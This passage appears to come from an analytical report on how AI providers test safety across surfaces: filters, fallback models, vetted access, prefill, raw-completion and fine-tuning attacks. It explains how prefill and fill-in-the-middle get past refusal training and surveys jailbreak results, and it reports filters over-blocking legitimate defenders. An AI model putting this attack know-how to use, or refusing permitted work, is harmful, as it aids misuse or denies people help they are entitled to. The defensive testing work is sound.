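This kind of protection works because the model tends to follow its system prompt. A hostile customer can exploit this tendency by writing a system prompt that tells the model it has a role, purpose or set of permissions that makes harmful answers acceptable. Only the API lets an attacker write the system prompt.

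xAI's results suggest that the extra control made little difference to Grok 4, which answered about 1% of harmful requests with a jailbreak in the system prompt and less than 0.5% with one in the user's message. But xAI's protective instructions, including a warning about jailbreaks, were apparently present, and xAI does not describe attackers who revised their prompts after each failure. This is weak evidence about a determined customer who starts from an empty prompt.

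Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 was generally more robust against misuse than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts. An overall misuse score would have shown only the improvement.

### Whether any API result describes a real product

Developers write system prompts for banks, tutors, game characters and many other uses, and few finished products run without one. One can therefore object that an API score measured without a system prompt doesn't describe any product, and that testing every prompt is impossible. The experiments by Park and colleagues give this objection some support, since an ordinary personality prompt could raise or lower the attack success rate by more than 50 points.

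Reporting separate API results for a bare prompt, a recommended prompt and a hostile prompt can answer most of this objection, though no single API figure can. The bare prompt is a baseline that any tester can reproduce exactly, and it stays the same from one model to the next, while the app's prompt changes. It is not a worst case, because a customer can write a system prompt that is more harmful than having none.

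The recommended prompt is one that the provider offers for developers to copy, and testing it shows what a careful developer can expect. Providers already have much of the material for this prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for claude.ai, and xAI publishes those for its consumer products. But a production prompt also contains instructions that a shop's chatbot doesn't need, such as the passage in Opus 5's prompt about how to explain a recent model launch to confused users. A provider should extract the safety instructions, combine them with the instructions of a typical product, and test the result on the API. Anthropic advises developers to add comparable safeguards, but without that test they have to guess how much of the app's benefit they will get.

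For the hostile prompt, the tester searches for the system prompt that produces the most harmful answers. API customers can choose their own prompts, so this is the result that matters for deliberate misuse. If the search is thorough, few developers' prompts should give worse results, but testing a single fixed jailbreak would not justify that conclusion.

None of these results gives the rate for a particular bank's chatbot, so the bank has to run the same requests with its own system prompt. A provider could still show how much ordinary products vary by drawing 20 customers' system prompts at random, with permission, and publishing the median and worst results. There is an 88% chance that the worst result would come from the worst tenth of all customers' prompts (1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>). Products built around a character need particular care because the failures Anthropic saw in Opus 5, across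 several policy areas, were concentrated in requests framed as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. A system prompt that tells the model to stay in character creates such a frame before the user types anything.

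## Testing with safety filters on, off and lifted for vetted users

The app and API comparisons so far mostly come from tests with the safety filters off. Customers normally use the models with the filters on, though a provider may lift some of them for people it has vetted. A published safety figure can therefore describe any of these three setups.

| What the tester runs | Question the result answers |
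|---|---|
| Capability test: refusal training removed or reduced, filters off | What could the model do for an attacker if every protection failed? |
| Trained-model test: the released weights, filters off | What does the model do when a filter misses a request, or when the provider has lifted it? |
| Full-system test: the released weights with one surface's filters, fallback models and monitoring | What does a user of that surface get? |

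Test results can differ widely between versions of the same model. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5.1 to run a voter-suppression campaign on simulated social media. A "helpful-only" version, with reduced refusal training, reached a median score of 29.5 out of 32, while the released model refused the task. Reporting only the refusal would hide the model's ability, and reporting only the score would greatly overstate how dangerous the product is. The safety filters were off in both tests, so neither result measures their effect.

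Refusals make a capability test hard to interpret, because a low score could reflect either inability or reluctance. For most of its biology red-teaming of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a helpful-only version, and even that version showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of tasks. For hacking, Anthropic used the released Mythos weights with the filters off. This seems fine for Mythos 5.1, which built a working exploit for the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, so refusals can't have lowered the score much. If the score had been 50%, a reader couldn't tell how much refusals had lowered it.

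The column headings are also confusing. The "API" figures for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 are for the trained model without the production filters that developers encounter on the real API. But Anthropic's June card says its Fable 5 results were run with filters and model switching on, and its Mythos 5 results without them. The September card then puts Fable 5's harmless response rate in the same "API" column as Fable 5.1's. The filters probably don't explain the gap of about two points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, since Mythos 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 without them, and they target a few subjects while most of the test covers others. Still, the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 rows may not be exact repeats of the same measurement, because another model could have written some of Fable 5's answers.

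### Which requests the filters stop

Claude Fable differs from Claude Mythos only in its safeguards. Anthropic added new filters to Fable 5 for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and the development of frontier language models. For cybersecurity, a probe checks the model's internal activations on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that acts as a classifier. The two results together determine whether the traffic is blocked.

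The apps then switch to an older Claude Opus model for the answer and notify the user. On the API, the request fails with a reason code unless the developer has opted in to the fallback. A tester who counts only refusals would find more over-refusal on the API than in the app, even though the weights and filters are the same. It is better to count answers from Fable, answers from the fallback model and blocks separately.

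The tester also has to record which fallback model was in use. Fable 5 launched with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for every subject. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with Opus 4.8 for cyber requests and Opus 5 for requests about biology and AI research.

### Who can have a filter lifted

At first, only members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners that defend critical software, could use Mythos 5. By September, vetted biologists could get Mythos 5.1 through a Life Sciences Verification Program. The equivalent Cyber Verification Program did not yet include the model, so Anthropic recommended that security professionals use Opus 5 with verified access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations can now apply for Mythos through either verification programme.

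A biology lab and a security firm each have a different filter lifted. These exemptions cannot be ranked by level of trust, so the inclusion rule requires a test of each. A single test with both filters off would cover both exemptions, but it would overstate what either user can do.

Anthropic's published tests do not match these groups well. Its automated behavioural audit, in which other models probe the target in simulated scenarios, ran "Mythos 5.1" with every filter on except the cyber ones. That is roughly the access a vetted security firm would get. But the exemption that a verification programme already offered for the model was for life sciences, and the published audit results have no column for it.

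It is also unclear whether vetted users are still blocked from prohibited cyber uses. Anthropic ran its exploit tests with all safeguards off and says the results reflect the capabilities available to people with cyber access to Mythos 5.1. If some blocks still apply to those people, the results are too high for them.

### Filter coverage and wrongly blocked work

Fable 5's cyber safety depends almost entirely on its filters. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5 without safeguards built a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts, and Opus 4.8 without safeguards did so in 8.8%. Anthropic publishes no such score for Fable 5. It argues that the filters trigger so consistently that Fable 5 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

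The evidence for this is good but incomplete. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser bugs into attacks, Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. With a sample of that size, the true miss rate on such runs could be as high as about 2%. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some work by then. Reports that give the share of runs flagged should also give a measure of how far the model had got. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the filters reached the ceiling of its test of harmful cyber exchanges, so the test can no longer measure further improvement.

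Measuring how often filters wrongly block work requires a separate sample of acceptable requests. Anthropic drew cyber-related sessions from real use of Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's filters blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's and Sonnet 5's. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. Sonnet 5's lighter filters missed some of the bug-hunting in compiled programs that they should have blocked.

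The trained model itself rarely blocks permitted security work. With filters off, Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of permitted security requests in Claude Code and refused 90.3% of malicious ones. These rates don't apply to Fable 5.1 users, because the filters would change both.

Filters can also lower performance on ordinary work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's launch results, where Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. paddo attributes the loss to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to hacking. Any provider with a vetted tier can measure this loss cleanly by comparing two configurations of the same weights.

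### Outside attempts to get past the filters

A test of a filter needs tasks that the model could complete without the filter, so Anthropic chose cyber tasks that the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. An automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their default filters. The app passes requests blocked on Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. If the test had done the same, the figure for Fable 5 would probably have been much higher. The 5% therefore seems to describe Fable 5 alone, and someone using the app could still try Opus 4.8.

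Outside testers worked on the filters too. They looked especially for a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks most or all cyber tasks at once.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single attack questions; some multi-step work; no reliable completion of long tasks |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks for single tasks, none universal |
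| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar filters | Five days to adapt one method, about five more on another | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks; none universal |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 public jailbreaks | No harmful single requests answered |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a weaker model |
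| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that could serve as a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Fable 5.1 | Automated attacker, 200 questions | Useful information on two |

The number of hours is limited evidence of robustness, because most of the bounty effort went into a different model with similar filters, and participants had no API access and could not rewind after a block. None of the unnamed partner's 30 public jailbreaks worked, but the UK institute's specialists needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions. Testing only published attacks therefore gives little evidence of what skilled attackers can do. The institute warned against treating its time and effort as a measure of robustness.

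In the four exploits against Fable 5.1 that needed a second model, the testers split the task into requests that looked harmless, which is the two-model method that Brown and colleagues measured. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results unaided. A control run could check this by giving testers the same tasks and the same number of hours with only the weaker model.

Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak of Fable 5 after its launch prompted US export controls, and that by 1 July the model had returned with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. The figure applies only to that one known technique. Because the classifier is new, the June red-team results describe an older system, although the model kept its name. A new filter needs a new full-system test even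 when the weights stay the same.

### When the fallback model answers

Handing a request to another model creates a problem that blocking doesn't. The other model may be easier to attack. paddo claims that in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. Anthropic's results for prompt injection support this for coding but not in general:

| Prompt injection test | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself | Successes against a fallback model |
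|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 4 of 5,471 runs | 1 of 1,653 runs |
| Coding, earlier automated attacker | 0 of 369 requests | 9.77% of requests |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 0 of 2,826 requests | All successes; about 89% of requests |
| Computer use | 1 | 1 |
| Browser use | 8 | 21 |

The 89% is an estimate, calculated by dividing the stronger attacker's success rate across all attempts (56.87%) by the share of requests that went to Opus 4.8 (about 64%).

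In coding, the cyber filter appears to have sent users to a model that attackers could hijack much more easily. The comparison isn't fair, though, because the filter determined which requests each model received, and the attacks that Fable 5.1 answered directly may have been weaker. Running all the attacks on Mythos 5.1 with the filters off would settle this, but Anthropic now requires outside evaluations to keep its blocking classifiers on.

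In the behavioural audit, Fable 5.1 with fallbacks scored slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, partly because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic notes that the fallback models are less able to give dangerous help, so more compliance does not necessarily mean more harm.

The inclusion rule assumes that adding a protection never makes a surface less safe, but a filter that switches requests to a fallback model can do that. A provider that uses fallbacks should therefore test the filtered surface separately, even if it has already tested the same weights with every filter off.

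Other filters can change the ranking of models. With reasoning on and no prompt injection probes, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5, the most robust Claude model in that setting, and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. With the probes on, it succeeded in 15.76% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 12.80% against Fable 5.1. A customer choosing between the two models for a product that runs the probes needs the results with probes on.

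### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI began verifying security professionals in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). By August, it offered two tiers of access under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as removing the system-level cyber filters from its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less. Specialist outlets can misread such tiers. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, for example, describes Blue as access with system-level safeguards.

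OpenAI measured how often each configuration completed a set of sensitive security requests. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* report the results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2% |
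| GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier restricted model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95% |

Lifting the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model kept refusing. Only different training changed the result. Daybreak Blue is still useful, since the filters also block more routine defence and this set concentrates on the riskiest dual-use work. But the table shows why a report should separate the effects of training from those of the filters. A reader told only that vetted users have "reduced safeguards" might expect a figure close to 95%, when the actual figure is 2%.

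The two companies' restricted versions therefore need different tests. Mythos has the same weights as Fable, so a test of the trained model applies to both. GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained differently, so its refusals, and perhaps its other behaviour, need to be tested from scratch. It also reached customers before its system card, which The Next Web reported at launch would come later.

OpenAI has since published a separate card for a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which its *Deployment safety* page lists separately from the documents for the general GPT-6 models. A separate card suits a model with its own training if the card repeats the general model's tests, so that readers can compare the results. This comparison matters more as capabilities grow. GPT-6 Astra, a general model, is the first that OpenAI rates "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches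 Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), such a model can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them in several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

### Data retention as part of an access level

Real-time filters can work without storing anything, but monitoring after the fact needs a record. In one of the Fable 5.1 exploits described above, the testers had the model write some of the components in separate conversations. A filter that checks one conversation at a time finds little to flag in such a case, while an investigator who can review the account's history has a better chance of noticing the pattern.

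Two customers with the same model and filters have different access levels if their retention terms differ. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's 30-day retention rule has applied since Fable 5. An inventory should have a separate entry for any customer exempt from such a rule.

Few of the usual tests would detect how much protection stored data adds, because they score each conversation by itself. A tester could split one harmful task over several conversations and days, record whether and how quickly the provider notices, and then repeat the test on an account without data retention for comparison. The provider's monitoring staff should not know which accounts belong to the test, or they may watch them more closely than usual.

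### What vetting costs defenders

Many security professionals have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetting can reduce these refusals, but it takes work. The Next Web lists identity verification, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations among the conditions for Daybreak. A large security company can meet these easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small open-source project may not bother. Biologists have a similar complaint, and Mowshowitz called the range of biology questions that sent Fable 5 users to Opus 4.8 "sometimes comically" broad.

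Arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 security-related sessions are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It blocks about 10 harmful sessions and 200 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the sessions it blocks are legitimate.

OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate defensive work, so it offers tiers that give more permissive models to users who accept more checks. Anthropic says it put robustness and coverage first to launch Fable 5 sooner, and planned to make the filters more precise afterwards. It has since allowed all Fable users to search source code for bugs, which helps defenders who never apply for vetting.

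These answers are reasonable where a missed attack could do great damage, and the fall in wrongly blocked work between Fable 5 and 5.1 suggests that Anthropic has acted on its promise. They are less convincing for people who can't easily prove who they are. Providers could let others measure this burden by publishing how many people apply, what share they approve and how long decisions take, with separate figures for companies and individuals. They should also report how much legitimate work remains blocked after approval. A defender who passed the checks for Daybreak Blue would still have got no help with 98% of OpenAI's test requests.

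## Testing prefill and raw completions

Prefill and raw completion need their own tests, because a model that refuses nearly every plain request may answer most of them once the user has written the start of the answer.

### How a prefill gets past refusal training

Given a request x, a model samples each token y<sub>t</sub> (a word or word fragment) from P(y<sub>t</sub> | x, y<sub><t</sub>), where y<sub><t</sub> is the tokens already in the answer. If the user supplies the first k tokens as a prefill, the model starts by sampling token k+1 from P(y | x, prefill). The prefill doesn't change the weights, but it takes the answer past the point where the model would usually refuse.

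The effect depends on where training has placed the refusal. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product of two factors:

P(h | x) = P(first k tokens of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first k tokens of h)

Training can make the rate of harmful answers very low just by making the model less likely to begin one, even if it remains as likely to complete those it begins. Suppose a model begins a harmful answer to 1 request in 1,000 and completes 60% of the harmful answers it begins. In a test with plain requests, the harmful rate is 0.06%. With a prefill that supplies the beginning of the harmful answer, the rate rises to 60%.

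Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that chat models come close to this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock refusals on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. When they prefilled a stock refusal in the pretrained version of the model, which has had no refusal training, its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to as little as 2.1%. The opening words alone can therefore make a model without refusal training look nearly as safe as one with it. Along harmful answers, the two versions' token predictions differed most over the first few tokens.

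Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. Human-written example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening for the training to correct.

### Training refusals that come later

Qi and colleagues tried to fix this with 256 training examples in which a refusal interrupts a harmful answer. Half the time the refusal came at the start, and otherwise after 1 to 100 harmful tokens. The attack success rate fell sharply:

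| Harmful tokens prefilled | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 42.1% | 51.5% | 56.1% | 57.0% |
| After the extra training | 2.8% | 2.9% | 3.4% | 4.5% |

The model lost little of its usefulness on ordinary tasks. It also resisted other attacks better. The success rate of attacks that add an optimised string of text to the request fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. Attackers usually search for a string that makes the model agree in its first few words, which exploits the same weakness as a prefill. That shared weakness is a good reason to run prefill tests even for a surface that does not accept prefill. The tests are easy to run and indicate what would follow if another attack got a harmful answer started, although they do not measure that surface's attack success rate.

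Longer prefills weaken the deeper refusals. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a GPT model to write long harmful answers, prefilled other models with the beginnings of those answers, and searched the next 50 tokens for a refusal. With 25 tokens prefilled, refusal rates on one set of requests fell from about 100% to below 10% for several models. Claude Sonnet 4's rate fell more slowly but was below 25% at 100 tokens. At 500 tokens, a version of Gemma 2 9B with deeper refusal training refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the set of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model.

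These rates count any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a failure, even if it is useless, so they are not attack success rates. For a 500-token prefill, someone must also first write 500 tokens of a harmful answer, and an attacker with another model willing to do that may not need the target model unless it is more capable. The grader should therefore count only help that goes beyond the prefill. *J-Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, distinguishes short fixed prefills from "deep" ones of several sentences or more, and test reports should do the same.

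*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, on three models, training in stages suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly as standard preference training. The effect was still strong between tokens 20 and 100, though the measurements stop at 128. *INSEP* (2026) describes a defence trained against 86 different openings and evaluated on a separate set. A provider that tests with the openings it trained on can't tell whether the model has learned to refuse or only to recognise the list.

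Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no training. At intervals, software copies the unfinished answer, inserts the marker that opens the model's turn, and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software stops the original answer. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 prefilled tokens. The check is separate from the model's weights, so it belongs in the inventory with the safety filters.

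### Raw completion and fill-in-the-middle

If a completion endpoint accepts the model's speaker markers, the user can write out a conversation and stop partway through the model's answer, which amounts to a prefill. The user can also leave the markers out, so the model continues the text like any other document.

Refusals are probably weaker in raw completions that omit the marker that opens the model's turn, because refusal training seems to tie refusals to that marker. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state at the marker. It distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy, and did consistently better than a classifier reading the last token of the answer. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment didn't test completion endpoints.

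Fill-in-the-middle endpoints, which code editors use for autocompletion, let the user supply the text after the answer as well as before it. The model samples the middle from P(middle | before, after), so an attacker can surround the gap with text that implies the model has already complied. Chat tests do not cover this, so testers have to rewrite each harmful request as a document with a piece missing.

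A tester can separate the effects by sending the same requests through four setups:

1. the ordinary chat API;
2. the completion endpoint, with the chat format reproduced exactly;
3. the completion endpoint with the chat format and a prefill;
4. the completion endpoint without any markers.

If the two chat-format setups without a prefill give different results, the tester has probably made a formatting mistake or found a difference in the filters. Each setup should also include harmless tasks, because a chat model without its usual format may ramble, and a low rate of harmful answers could then reflect incoherence instead of safety.

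### Fifty open-weight models

The largest study of prefill attacks is *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), by researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. They tested 50 models with 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 strategies for writing a prefill and produced five variants of each for every request, giving 115 attempts per request and 20,585 answers per model.

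Two other models graded the answers without seeing the prefills. One scored how much each answer helped with the harmful request, and the other classified the answer as harmful or not. In the main results, an attempt counts as successful only if the score is at least 4 out of 5 and the second model labels the answer harmful.

Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five variants of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. The study reports two rates:

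- Best strategy: max<sub>a</sub> (1/179) Σ<sub>r</sub> S(r, a)
- Any strategy: (1/179) Σ<sub>r</sub> max<sub>a</sub> S(r, a)

The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who makes five attempts with one good method, while the any-strategy rate describes one who works through all 115 prefills. For comparison, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill and divided the answers into 23 groups of five.

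| Model | Best strategy: no prefill → prefill | Any strategy: no prefill → prefill |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528) | 53.6% → 96.1% | 83.2% → 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% → 91.6% | 8.9% → 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% → 90.5% | 29.6% → 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% → 87.2% | 7.3% → 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% → 73.7% | 16.2% → 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% → 32.4% | 0.6% → 75.4% |
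| GPT-OSS-120B, prefill in the reasoning | 0.6% → 17.3% | 0.6% → 25.1% |

Their summary puts Qwen3-Next Instruct above 90% for its best strategy, but their detailed results give the 87.2% shown here. With 179 requests, the margin of error on a figure like GLM-4.7's 74% is about 6 points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But every model family was vulnerable, and larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

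#### Why the baseline needs as many attempts

Repeated attempts alone can produce a high success rate. If a model gave harmful help in 2% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 115 attempts would be about 90% (1 − 0.98<sup>115</sup>). Comparing 115 prefilled attempts with one plain request would therefore confuse the effect of repetition with the effect of the prefill.

The equal baseline mainly changes how to interpret the DeepSeek-R1 result. Its any-strategy rate of 99.4% is close to Kimi's 100%, but simply repeating the request to DeepSeek-R1 already succeeds on 83.2% of requests. Prefill therefore adds only 16 points for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 91 for Kimi. DeepSeek-R1's main problem is weak refusal training, while Kimi's refusals are strong unless someone else writes the opening of its response.

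GPT-OSS-120B normally reasons before it answers. In the baseline without prefill, skipping the reasoning stage alone raised its any-strategy rate from 0.6% to 29.6%. Adding prefill then raised the rate to 100%.

A prefill does more than get past refusals, since it also affects pretrained models with no refusal training. In the largest one in the study, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a prefill raised the best-strategy rate from 53.6% to 89.9%. It probably helped by keeping the model on the task, and some of the gain in chat models may have the same cause.

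#### Choosing the prefill and the grader

Across six recent models, the most successful prefill strategy had an average success rate of 73.7%, while a generic expression of agreement averaged 19.6%. In a separate study described by Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, slight changes to the opening substantially changed the success rate. A tester who tries only one stock opening may therefore miss most of the vulnerability.

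Prefills written for a particular model did better still on Qwen3-Next Thinking. One raised the success rate from 32.4%, the best for any general strategy, to 54.8%, and ending the model's reasoning early after that prefill raised it to 83.8%. On GPT-OSS-120B, a tailored prefill reached 92.2%, about the same as the best general strategy, but reduced the model's ability less. It lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 4.8 points, while most general prefills with the reasoning skipped lowered it by 10 to 54. Testers should measure this loss, because a model that complies but can no longer reason is less useful to an attacker. The loss gives little protection, however, against the many harmful requests that need only factual recall.

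The graders disagreed often enough to change the results. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the any-strategy rate was 95.5% with one grader and 100% with the other, but only 75.4% when both had to flag the same answer. On Qwen3-Next Instruct without prefill, the rate was 11.2% with one grader and 69.8% with the other. Requiring agreement is a sensible way to avoid overstating the danger, but reports should give each grader's rate beside the combined one.

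For most of the reasoning models, the harmful material appeared in the reasoning, and a refusal often followed in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, which is right for open weights because the user can read everything the model writes. On a hosted surface that hides the reasoning, the user might see only the refusal. A hosted surface may also have filters that catch a prefilled answer, which this study did not include.

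The requests were mostly for general information rather than specialised technical help, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Both facts seriously limit any estimate of real-world harm, but they matter less for the comparison with the baseline, which used the same requests and graders.

Attackers can also remove refusals by changing the weights, which in this study succeeded about as often as trying every prefill. But prefill needs only a few lines of code and no training, so it makes sense to test it first.

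### Prefill on hosted APIs

In *Prefill-Based Jailbreak*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the attack on six hosted models in the first version of the paper and fourteen in a later one. They used both a fixed prefill and one that an automated search kept improving. In the first version, success rates on Claude were low. This may not conflict with the collapse in refusals that Zhang and colleagues found in Claude Sonnet 4, because Zhang's team prefilled long stretches of a harmful answer and measured only whether the model refused.

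Li and colleagues also ran a control in which the prompt asked the model to begin its answer with the chosen words. The model then has to generate those words itself and can refuse. Comparing this with a real prefill separates the effect of the wording from the effect of controlling the answer. The control also gives an estimate of what an attacker could still do after a provider withdraws prefill.

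#### Which services still accept it

On Anthropic's API, a prefill is a final message with the assistant's role, and newer models reject it with an error. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note for agent-building software, dates the change to Claude 4.6 and says it also applies on Amazon's and Google's platforms. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, cormierjohn, a customer of the data platform Databricks, reports the same error from Claude Opus 4.7. So switching hosts doesn't seem to restore prefill.

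Many other models still supported prefill in mid-2026. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found 22 that supported it through OpenRouter, which gives access to models from many providers. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models they prefilled. According to Do, OpenAI's API, Amazon Bedrock and some models on Google's Vertex AI reject a final assistant message, while common self-hosting software does not block it by default. A company that puts an open-weight model behind its own API may therefore be offering prefill without having decided to.

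Testers should check whether prefill works for each combination of model and host by sending a harmless half-sentence as the start of the model's answer. If the model continues from the middle of the sentence, it does. An accepted request isn't enough to show this, because a host could treat the half-sentence as a finished earlier turn and let the model start a new answer.

#### What legitimate users lost

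Anthropic used to recommend prefill for formatting, role-play and skipping introductory remarks. Prefill did not work with extended thinking even then. Developers can now do much of the formatting with structured outputs, which force an answer to fit a format they specify. For the rest, they can put instructions in the system prompt, though the model may not follow them exactly.

Some people lost work without meaning to use prefill. In the forum post *Bug*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes Claude sessions that ran for several turns and then failed with the prefill error, after using 130 credits. The user suspects that the tool had put one of the model's own messages last in the conversation. A provider can reduce this kind of damage with a long notice period and a clear error message.

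Safety researchers have a stronger complaint about losing prefill, because they use it to put a model into rare situations, such as the middle of a harmful plan, and see whether it continues. Withdrawing prefill removes an easy attack, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the model would behave if another attack got it to start a harmful answer. For a highly capable hosted model, withdrawal still seems the better choice, since most ordinary uses have substitutes. The provider could keep prefill for vetted testers and list that access as a separate entry in its inventory.

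After a provider withdraws prefill, API customers can still insert earlier answers that the model never gave, as long as the conversation ends with a user message. A tester who drops the prefill test for a new model should keep a test with fabricated earlier turns.

### When the model recognises inserted text

Inserted text may not resemble what the model would have written. If the model detects the difference, a prefill test may measure how it responds to tampering rather than how it continues an answer it began itself.

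Wang and colleagues tested this with harmless preferences, such as whether a model would choose indie games or blockbusters. They kept questions that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings, then inserted text arguing for one side into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn. They recorded whether the model returned to its usual choice, and then asked it whether someone else had written any of its earlier text.

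When the inserted text opposed its preference, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most effective way of asking, it identified text inserted into its reasoning 95% of the time. Recognising an insertion and resisting it were nearly unrelated across models (a correlation of 0.08), so a tester can't use one to estimate the other.

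When Wang and colleagues simply asked models to continue altered conversations, the models almost never mentioned the alteration, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. Checking the answers for signs of suspicion will therefore miss most cases.

How much recognition matters depends on what the test is for. An attacker's prefill is also text the model did not write, so a model that spots it and refuses has a real defence against misuse. However, clumsy test prefills can make this defence look stronger than it would be against a careful attacker. In tests of whether a model would continue its own bad behaviour, recognition undermines the result more directly, because the model may stop only when it can tell that the earlier steps were not its own.

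That second kind of test may already be affected. When Wang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.5 records attributing seriously harmful actions to it, it disowned 88% of them when asked. The researchers had no genuine examples of such behavior for comparison, so some of those answers may be a reaction to the harmful content.

Technical details can also reveal an insertion. The testing software Inspect had added hidden tags to some messages, which Claude Opus 4.5 cited as evidence that the text wasn't its own. Removing the tags changed the results. Claude models also identified inserted reasoning more often after another model had rephrased it, and less often when the text imitated their own style.

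Testers should therefore inspect the raw request for such traces and write at least some prefills in the style of the model under test. They should ask the model about tampering only after saving its answer, because warning a model beforehand made it resist more and disown more of its own text. If the refusal rate falls when the prefills become more natural, testers should report the lower rate for misuse.

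## Testing models that customers can fine-tune

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can affect every answer the model gives afterwards, whereas a prefill changes the start of one answer. Testers of a fine-tuning service have to judge a model that did not exist when the provider wrote its system card.

### From upload to serving

A job on such a service usually goes through five steps:

1. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, each with the answer that the model should learn to give.
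2. The provider screens the file. Microsoft looks for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.
3. The provider trains the model on the file.
4. The provider tests the result. Microsoft checks for harmful responses before the customer can deploy the tuned model.
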